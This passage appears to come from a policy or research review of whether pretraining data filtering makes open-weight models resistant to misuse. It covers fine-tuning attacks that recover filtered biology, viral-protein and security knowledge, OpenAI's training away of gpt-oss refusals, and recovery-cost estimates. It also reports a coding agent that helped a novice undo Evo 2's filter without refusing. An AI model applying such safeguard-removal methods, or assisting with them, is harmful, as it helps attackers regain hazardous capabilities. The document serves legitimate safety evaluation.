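| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering barely changed the models' general ability. On questions where the models could not compare answer options, the filtered ones scored about the same as guessing. On the stricter multiple-choice questions, they kept half or more of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that margin may come from knowledge that slipped through the filter, and some may come from skill at eliminating implausible options.

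Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar partial effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to guessing, while the models kept their useful abilities. If that means the margin over guessing shrank by a third, a model that would have scored 55% on four-option questions would score 45%. The reduction is worthwhile, but a developer could not honestly claim that it removed the knowledge.

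### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, a test that unlearned models often fail. The models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. For comparison, the team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text. The same harmless training quickly undid its protection.

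They then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The test also favored the attacker, because the papers included some that WMDP's creators had used to write its questions.

A different attack did better. The researchers searched for a change to the model's activations that would make it answer a small set of questions correctly, then applied the same change while it answered other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version of the test, but not when the answers were scored separately. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models tricks for choosing among options.

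Filtering offers little protection if the user supplies the missing knowledge. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still understand and use information they hadn't been trained on. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this. None of the defenses the team tried stopped an attacker who combined fine-tuning with text in the prompt.

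The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, by adding documents in which another model had corrupted the facts. This slowed later learning slightly, but it often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, including an unfiltered baseline, several filtered versions and versions with circuit breaking, along with code and data. Anyone with a few graphics processors can repeat the attacks or try stronger ones, which makes this filtering claim unusually easy to check. The release did not include the documents that the filter removed. An outsider who wants the same fine-tuning data has to apply for access to WMDP's collection of papers.

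### Resistant compared with what

The first public accounts were optimistic. In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Stephen Casper of UK AISI said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." UK AISI later reported that filtering was more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defenses added after training. The comparison is fair, but those defenses were so weak that a tenfold improvement could still be easy to overcome.

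*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the full fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The experiment does not establish the second figure, because O'Brien and colleagues' runs did not bring the filtered models level with the unfiltered one. The $50 therefore covers only a partial recovery. The cost of a full recovery is unknown, though it could still be modest.

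*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not much, because anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expected data to be the main obstacle. They infer that good data might take tens of thousands of dollars and significant expert help, based on what WMDP cost to create. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. They did not test how good the data has to be, so the largest part of their estimated recovery cost is also the least certain.

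By autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on filtering, worried that the paper had been too optimistic. He wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune the models on relevant data or supply it in the prompt. He thought the paper should have stressed this instead of concentrating on what filtering could do. He also thought Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro looked weak.

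A footnote in *Deep Ignorance* played down the danger of supplying hazardous text to a filtered model, since anyone who could find the text could read it. O'Brien now thinks this argument relied too much on what chatbots were like in 2025. AI agents can run experiments around the clock, and he finds them a great help even though he already knows how to code. An attacker may therefore gain a lot from a model that understands a document, even if the model adds no facts of its own. The paper's measurements are still valid, but they support a weaker conclusion about safety than they seemed to in 2025.

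### Viral proteins

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, and so learns which changes a protein is likely to tolerate. Scientists use these models to study and design proteins, but a model with knowledge of viruses could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

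Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI and Oxford, trained models of one such design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with an unfiltered model at each size for comparison. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the training entries), and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%). The broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but at 650 million weights it damaged the model's grasp of viral sequences only about 1.6 times as much.

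The researchers also compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. From the smallest to the largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both. Filtering therefore had more effect on larger models.

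A developer who reported only the average loss would give a misleading account of what the model had lost, because the loss varied widely among viruses. Most of it came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models handled best. For some other families, the filtered model ranked mutations almost as well as its unfiltered counterpart.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then closed the gap. For the model with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100, a standard data-center chip, and Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at $47 to $79. At the same hourly rate, fine-tuning the 650-million-weight model would cost about $15, and the 150-million-weight model about $1. They think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

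The recovery held up under further training. Maiwald and colleagues gave the recovered model and its unfiltered twin the same further training on laboratory measurements, and the two ended within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins that neither had trained on. The filtered model that had not been through recovery ended 0.063 behind. The recovered models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but by much less than they had improved on viral ones.

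In another experiment, they trained the filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered twin. This gain doesn't prove that the filter let viral knowledge through, because fine-tuning on harmless data may do more than uncover what a model already knew. Mutations affect viral and non-viral proteins in many of the same ways, so the model could have improved by learning more about proteins in general.

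The comparison with the twin was also unfair because the twin had not had the same training. Once it had, it was 0.091 ahead. The original gap works out to about 0.116, so harmless training had closed only about a fifth of it. A tester therefore needs to fine-tune the twin as well, and should be careful about inferring hidden knowledge where skills carry over from neighboring subjects. Harmless data is still a good test for unrelated facts.

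Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tried only one kind of fine-tuning, so an attack that needs fewer resources may exist. Their scores measure how well the models perform on viral proteins, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate danger from those scores. They withheld the models, the removed sequences and the fine-tuning code because the findings could help someone undo a filter, so outsiders can follow the published method but cannot run the test on the same models.

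### Evo 2, a filtered model without a twin

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA and other genetic sequences. Its developers left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans and other animals, plants and fungi. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the version with 7 billion weights in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, using BioRiskEval, their set of tests for dangerous biological abilities.

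Researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and measured how well it predicted the sequences of others. This resembles the held-out-facts test, except that related viruses have similar sequences, so learning some of them helps with the rest. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100, the model predicted a species left out of the fine-tuning about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. Its predictions were much worse when the left-out virus came from a different genus, the next broader grouping. In one case, 1,000 fine-tuning steps improved predictions by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

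Fine-tuning also improved Evo 2's ranking of mutations in viruses that infect humans. The correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 hours on an H100, or about $116 at the price Maiwald and colleagues use. That put Evo 2 close to an ESM-2 model trained with viral proteins, although both correlations were modest.

Wei and colleagues also argue that Evo 2 had some of the ability before fine-tuning. A linear probe they trained on a small share of the measurements reached 0.159 without any fine-tuning of the model. But a similar probe reached about 0.10 on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model that had never trained on DNA sequences. The probe can therefore learn a good deal from the measurements alone, and only the difference between the two scores is evidence about Evo 2.

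That difference doesn't show that the filter failed, because a model can learn general rules from the genomes of bacteria and animals that also apply to viruses. Without a version of Evo 2 trained without the filter, nobody can tell how much of the ability the filter prevented, or whether fine-tuning restored all of it. ESM-2 is a poor substitute because it learns from proteins and has a different design.

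### Making the missing subject harder to teach

Several groups have tried to make hazardous knowledge harder to recover by changing how models are trained. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. At the largest size they tested, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents produced a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filter became more effective as training compute increased.

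These large factors measure how ignorant the model is before anyone fine-tunes it, not how quickly it learns afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that speed directly in *DETER*. They trained models of up to about one billion weights on educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter removed the fifth of the text that a classifier rated most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER trained the model for one step in reverse on some of the removed medical text, much as gradient difference does with a finished model.

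Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the unfiltered twin did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Model size | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Word-level filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
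| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took 20 times as much medical text as undoing document filtering. Undoing the removal of individual words took only about twice as much as undoing document filtering, although word removal had eliminated much more knowledge from Rathi and Radford's models. The amount of text needed to undo document filtering did not grow with model size, unlike in the protein study.

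DETER's relative advantage is large, but the absolute amounts are tiny. Two million tokens is about 20 novels' worth of text, and by a rough calculation the fine-tuning would cost a few cents. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the attacks they tried broke every method, and they don't claim that the trend would continue for larger models or truly hazardous subjects. They weakened the reverse steps at the largest size to protect general ability, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

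The PubMed measure may also make recovery look easier than it is. Research abstracts have a distinctive style, and a model trained mostly on web pages can improve its predictions by learning that style without learning much medicine. The unfiltered twin, whose performance set the target, was not fine-tuned on PubMed and so didn't get this benefit. On medical exam questions, DETER's models scored below those with document filtering throughout the attack, though by the end the models with word-level filtering were doing no better than DETER's.

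### Why the results look so different

The studies seem to disagree about whether filtering lasts. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable. Some of the disagreement comes from how far each group took its tests and what it counted as recovery.

| Study | Subject removed | Fine-tuning data | Share of original training data | Result |
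|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Hazardous biology text | 305 million tokens | 0.06% | Below the twin on biology questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion weights | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% | Level with the twin |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone, 1 billion weights | Medical text | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% | Level with the twin on PubMed text |
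| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER, 1 billion weights | Medical text | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% | Level with the twin on PubMed text |

The language-model attack that fell short and the protein attack that succeeded used about the same amount of computing, and the protein models needed more fine-tuning data. It was reasonable for O'Brien and colleagues to compare their result with safeguards that failed in a few hundred steps, and for Maiwald and colleagues to compare theirs with an ordinary person's budget.

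Another reason is probably that the tests require different abilities. Proteins in the same family follow similar patterns, so each new sequence helps a model predict many others. The answer to a question about a particular experiment is usually in only a few documents, and other papers help much less. O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on each hazardous paper only twice, which may be too little to learn the details. The fast recovery on PubMed fits this explanation, since predicting typical medical text is easier than recalling a fact. No study has isolated the effect by giving the same models both kinds of test after several different amounts of fine-tuning.

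The most important difference for safety is how easily an attacker can get the missing data. Public databases hold the viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues filtered out, already labeled by virus, so downloading them would cost almost nothing. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding data out of their estimate, but they warn that this may not be reasonable for other subjects. Hazardous text, for example, is scattered among papers, manuals and websites, and someone has to recognize what is relevant and check that it is correct.

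The $80 figure for proteins is therefore close to the full recovery cost for anyone who knows how to fine-tune, while the $50 figure for the language model leaves out what is probably the largest expense. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to dangerous data as well as to models. Their results partly support this, because models trained without one viral family mostly did not make up for the gap by learning from other families. But such controls would do little about sequences that have been public for years.

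The argument that public weights are enough is stronger for filtered models than for unlearned ones. If further training on harmless text leaves the model's score unchanged and an unfiltered twin scores much higher, a tester has good evidence that the model never learned the material. But a developer who says that the model cannot help with weapons is making a stronger claim. The tester can refute it by teaching the model the material with little effort, and otherwise can only report which attacks failed and how much effort they took.

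Any such figure also goes out of date as the expertise it assumes becomes easier to get. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes a person without biology training who undid Evo 2's filtering in a weekend with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which never refused. GovAI still judges the risk of misuse from the altered model to be low, because other public biological models already perform better. Where better models are public, making one model's filtering hard to undo gives little protection, because an attacker can download another.

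## What public weights show and what they leave hidden

Researchers who study filtering can train an unfiltered twin when they need one. A company that releases a filtered model may publish only the finished weights and keep the twin, the training data and its own tests private. Commercial releases are therefore a hard test for the second step of the argument, that public weights give outsiders what they need to check the developer's claim. Two such releases are Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after trying to work out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

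### Moonshot's account of its own filter

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines an already trained model. Most of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarizes Moonshot's report that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot attributed the rise to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the mid-training data, the text and code that a model reads between its first training and reinforcement learning.

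For the public release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages but did not train a new model from scratch. Whatever K3 had already learned about security presumably stayed in the weights, so the claim is much narrower than the one O'Brien and colleagues could make about models trained on filtered data from the start.

Moonshot then ran its own test, xdev-bench-hard. Each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defenses switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run whatever the attacker wants. Moonshot reports that the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks and the unfiltered version 90.5%. K3 had scored 33%, according to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.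 So the new training added 57.5 points, and removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

Even that sixth is uncertain, because the test seems to be small. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists scores on the same test for two other companies' models: 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 57.1% for GLM-5.3. Along with Moonshot's two figures, these are the scores a model would get for solving 18, 12, 17 and 19 tasks out of 21. No smaller test could produce all four, though one with 42 or 63 tasks could. If there are 21, the data removal cost the model two tasks, and the standard error of the difference is about

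$$\sqrt{\frac{0.905\cdot 0.095+0.810\cdot 0.190}{21}}\approx 0.107$$

or 10.7 points, which is more than the difference itself. The formula treats the two versions as if they had faced separate tasks. They presumably faced the same ones, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, but two tasks are still very few. The jump from K3 would be ten tasks and is much harder to put down to chance.

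The size of the reduction also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that every task is equally hard and that attempts are independent, which is a big simplification. The filtered version, which solves 81.0% of tasks within three attempts, would then succeed on 42.5% of single attempts, since $1-(1-0.425)^3\approx 0.81$. The unfiltered version would succeed on 54.4%, a gap of about 12 points. With ten attempts, both versions would solve more than 99% of the tasks and the gap would almost vanish. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them, but someone who has the weights can retry for as long as they can pay for the computing.

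Moonshot's case rests on the reduction and on its statement, reported by Maier, that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, xdev-bench-hard, which fits with that statement. But a developer could make the same argument without having removed anything.

### What outsiders can measure

Anyone with suitable tests can measure the released model's capabilities, as the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has done. Colville reports that K3.1 Pro got the highest score of any open-weight model on the company's cybersecurity tests and, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models, refused no questions on safety grounds, so refusals did not lower its score.

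Colville's wording implies that Artificial Analysis did this before Moonshot published the weights on November 4 (November 5 in China). If so, it presumably used Moonshot's own service, as it would for a closed model. Outsiders often don't need the weights to find out how well a model performs.

The weights help when a service limits what a tester can do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, before Moonshot released K3's weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the British and American agencies ran only selected evaluations because of how K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall ability was less certain because it relied on a single benchmark. UK AISI planned to run its standard cybersecurity tasks on K3 once the weights were public. A tester with the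 weights can fine-tune the model, keep a copy that the developer can't change, and run it on their own machines, although running it is a large undertaking because the compressed files alone take up about 1.4 terabytes. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the license allows these uses, with extra conditions only for businesses that sell the model as a service or put it in very large products.

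Testers can also use benchmarks that Moonshot did not write. The agencies tested K3 on Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which grades progress through 16 abilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to arbitrary code execution. K3 scored 32%. It never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, against 91.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The K3 and K3.1 Pro scores come from different testers and perhaps different setups. Because both models are public, an outsider can run them with the same setup to find out how much of the apparent improvement is real.

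Checking Moonshot's statement about closed models is harder. The agencies tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An ordinary tester would therefore be comparing an unrestricted open model with restricted closed ones, and might wrongly conclude that K3.1 Pro was the best at hacking. Public weights for K3.1 Pro don't help, because the tester still lacks unrestricted access to the closed models.

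As of early November 2026, no outsider appears to have published a cybersecurity test or any kind of recovery test run on the released weights of K3.1 Pro. This is unsurprising so soon after the release, but it means all the evidence about Moonshot's filter still comes from Moonshot.

### Without the unfiltered version

Moonshot has not published the unfiltered version, xdev-bench-hard or the data it removed. The earlier K3 is public, so it might seem to be a substitute for the unfiltered version. Let $G$ be the points that the new training added and $R$ the points that the data removal took away. Someone who ran both public models on Moonshot's test would find only the net change:

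$$G-R=81-33=48$$

Moonshot's figures, $G=57.5$ and $R=9.5$, satisfy this equation. So do $G=48$ and $R=0$, in which case the removal achieved nothing, and $G=67$ and $R=19$, in which case the unfiltered version would have solved every task. Only a test of the unfiltered version can distinguish these cases. K3's design also differs slightly, because Moonshot replaced some of its attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones.

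O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing their unfiltered model along with the filtered ones. Moonshot has a good reason not to do the same, since its unfiltered model would be better at hacking. It could instead give that model to a few trusted testers, but the check would then depend on the company's cooperation, which public weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

Outsiders also can't establish why the released model still scores 81%. The filter may have missed much of the security material, or ordinary coding skill may be enough to exploit most flaws, in which case a stricter filter would hardly help. Moonshot's view is closer to the second explanation. Colville reports that the company concluded better coding data had improved the model's hacking along with everything else. To check this, a tester would need to know what Moonshot removed and what it kept, which nobody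 can determine from the weights.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. When K3 did poorly at developing exploits, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason. Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may pass on some abilities better than others. If Moonshot had said that it filtered K3's training data, the same low score would have looked like evidence that the filter worked.

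A recovery test of K3.1 Pro is possible, but it would lack a natural target because Moonshot has reported the unfiltered version's score only on its private test. A tester could set a different target, such as Claude Opus 5.5's 91.0% on ExploitBench, and report the cost of fine-tuning K3.1 Pro to reach it. This would not show whether Moonshot's removal claim is accurate, partly because fine-tuning can teach a model the skill of exploiting software. But the cost may be the more useful number for someone worried about attacks.

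### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer has everything these outside testers lack. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used some of it before releasing gpt-oss. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material, especially in biology, out of its training data with a filter from an earlier model, and had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It had also trained the finished model to refuse dangerous requests.

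The researchers assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals, and tried to find out how capable it could then become. Their imagined attacker had expertise in machine learning, could collect specialized data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without hurting its general abilities. Then they fine-tuned it further, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, with the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

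For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it worked, since browsing had improved earlier models' results. The training questions included public ones, such as WMDP's biology and chemistry sets, and OpenAI's own, such as a set on practical laboratory knowledge and the browsing data behind its Deep Research product. Early experiments showed that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

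The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did in biology.

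| Test | Against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench, problems with unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

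On four more tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek with a browser. Fine-tuning raised scores partly by reducing refusals. On the questions about biological weapons, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer, and the fine-tuned model outscored human experts.

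Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons probably exaggerate gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because they did not fine-tune the other models. An attacker could fine-tune them, which might close the gap.

The cybersecurity training did much less. It used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges that were not in the training set, but the improvement was within the margin of error, and the model still did worse than o3. In simulated networks that required a series of attacks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up too soon. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. The researchers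 estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after this fine-tuning. This conclusion describes how capable the model can become, which is more useful than a refusal rate, but it doesn't test whether the data filter worked.

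Wallace and colleagues came closest to testing their data measures when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general benchmarks. OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology data. After the same training against refusals, the two models also did about equally well on biology, so the researchers concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect. The finding is fairly credible because OpenAI was reporting evidence against its own measure. But o4-mini is only a rough substitute for a version of gpt-oss trained without the halving. The comparison also doesn't test the filter for hazardous material, which o4-mini may have had as well.

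The researchers thought the result might mean that attackers couldn't quickly improve gpt-oss by training it on more biology text. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that training on the documents removed by filtering might have improved the model further. The same kind of attack brought the filtered protein models level with their unfiltered twins. OpenAI had the removed documents and could have tried this attack, while an outsider would have to collect similar ones.

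### What METR saw

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to comment on its method, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR saw an early draft of the paper, transcripts of tests, and a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, not gpt-oss. Reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

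OpenAI's guidelines required recommendations to be feasible within 14 business days and to use data OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and called six urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. METR asked for checks on that test, and OpenAI found and fixed problems that had inflated scores. METR also asked for training data that resembled the test more closely, so OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors. Other urgent requests were for separate figures on refusals and on lack of ability, and for a clear description of the attacker OpenAI had in mind.

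OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed. That recommendation was for OpenAI to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

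METR's review improved the study, and METR could ask for changes before the release, which nobody working from public weights could have done. But the review took place under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account. METR says its conclusions didn't change, though it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR could judge the method but had to rely on OpenAI for the results.

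### Repeating the study from outside

Someone who downloads gpt-oss can repeat parts of OpenAI's study. Methods for removing refusals are public, as are several of the biology question sets and the capture-the-flag challenges. They would not have OpenAI's reinforcement-learning software, its internal biology data or the version of o3 that doesn't refuse. OpenAI also withheld the fine-tuned models. This is sensible, since they are more useful to an attacker than the released model, but outsiders can't check how thorough the fine-tuning was.

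Outsiders also have some advantages over OpenAI's team. They have no release date to meet, and they can use better fine-tuning methods as these appear. The team had little data for some skills (it had no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software, for instance), so someone with better data might well get further. That would show that OpenAI's estimate of the worst case was too low.

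Outsiders would still struggle to refute OpenAI's conclusion that the model stays below High. If an outsider raised gpt-oss's score on protocol errors by 15 points, OpenAI could reply that High is a higher bar, or that it depends on a judgment of all the evidence, and outsiders would have no published number to rebut this with. They can refute such a claim only if the developer says in advance which result would count against it. Publishing a threshold would reveal much less than publishing the training data, so OpenAI's refusal to share the threshold is harder to justify than its decision to withhold the fine-tuned models.

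The second step of the argument for public weights therefore holds for only some parts of a removal claim. The table shows what a tester can settle with the weights alone.

| Part of the claim | What the weights alone settle | What else a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level | How well the released model does on any test the tester has, with refusals removed | The developer's own test, to check its published score; closed models without safeguards, to check a comparison with them |
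| Size of the reduction | Nothing | The unfiltered twin |
| Cause of the reduction | Whether refusals explain a low score, but not whether data removal does | The twin, and records of what the developer removed |
| Durability | That the safeguard is weak, if a cheap attack succeeds; never that it would withstand every attack | A target, such as the twin's score or a published threshold; ideally the removed data |

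## Who runs the tests, with what means, and how soon

For public weights to serve as a check, capable outsiders must also run the test and publish the result in time to matter. Outsiders do measure the abilities of new open-weight models, often within days. Recovery tests are rarer and slower, because they need suitable data and much more computing power.

### What a test of a very large model would cost

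Downloading K3.1 Pro is slow but inexpensive. ITHome puts the file of 2.8 trillion weights at about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight. The smaller file would take about 31 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second and would fit on an ordinary external drive.

Running the model is harder because no consumer graphics card can hold it. K3, on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, is a mixture of experts. In most of its layers, each token passes through only 16 of 896 separate blocks. Each token uses about 104 billion weights, but the next token may need different blocks, so all the blocks have to stay in memory. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes tests that spread K3 across eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-center chips. LMSYS, which develops free software for running large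 models, had to rewrite much of that software for K3's unusual design, with help from Moonshot and Nvidia.

LMSYS also fine-tuned K3. A 12-hour run on 64 GB300 chips raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. To keep the job manageable, the engineers used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices beside each large one. A layer that used to multiply its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ now computes

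$$Wx+B(Ax)$$

and only $A$ and $B$ change during training.

This run had nothing to do with hazardous knowledge, but it gives a basis for estimating what a recovery test would cost. It used 64 × 12 = 768 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues assumed about $4 an hour for an H100, an older chip, and a GB300 might cost twice that. A single run would not be enough, since Qi and colleagues had to repeat each attack five times to see how much the results varied. Three attacks with five runs each, on both K3.1 Pro and the earlier K3 for comparison, make 30 runs:

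$$30\times 768\times(\$4\ \text{to}\ \$8)\approx \$92{,}000\ \text{to}\ \$184{,}000$$

Measuring the results could cost as much again. In the simulated company network that the British and American agencies used, each attempt may take up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts for each of the 30 fine-tuned versions would take up to 30 billion. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million that it writes. At those prices, 30 billion tokens would cost between $60,000 and $300,000, although a tester could save money by screening most versions with a cheaper test. The total would be a few hundred thousand dollars before salaries. A government institute or a large security company can afford that, but most university groups cannot.

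Testing small models is far cheaper. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, now open to everyone, lets users fine-tune models on the company's machines, including the trillion-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, gives a price of $0.44 per million tokens for a model with eight billion weights, and says this is two to four times the cost of the computing alone. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens, so it would cost about $134 on Tinker, or $34 to $67 on rented chips. This agrees with Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of $50.

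A hosted service also makes the work easier for people with little experience. But the tester again depends on a company's permission.

Calculating from the released weights whether a model will resist fine-tuning would take much less compute than fine-tuning it to find out. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring the information left in a model is not enough to determine this. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ gives the same output with $a=b=1$ as with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. But one step of training changes the output by an amount proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second, so the second learns about fifty times as fast.

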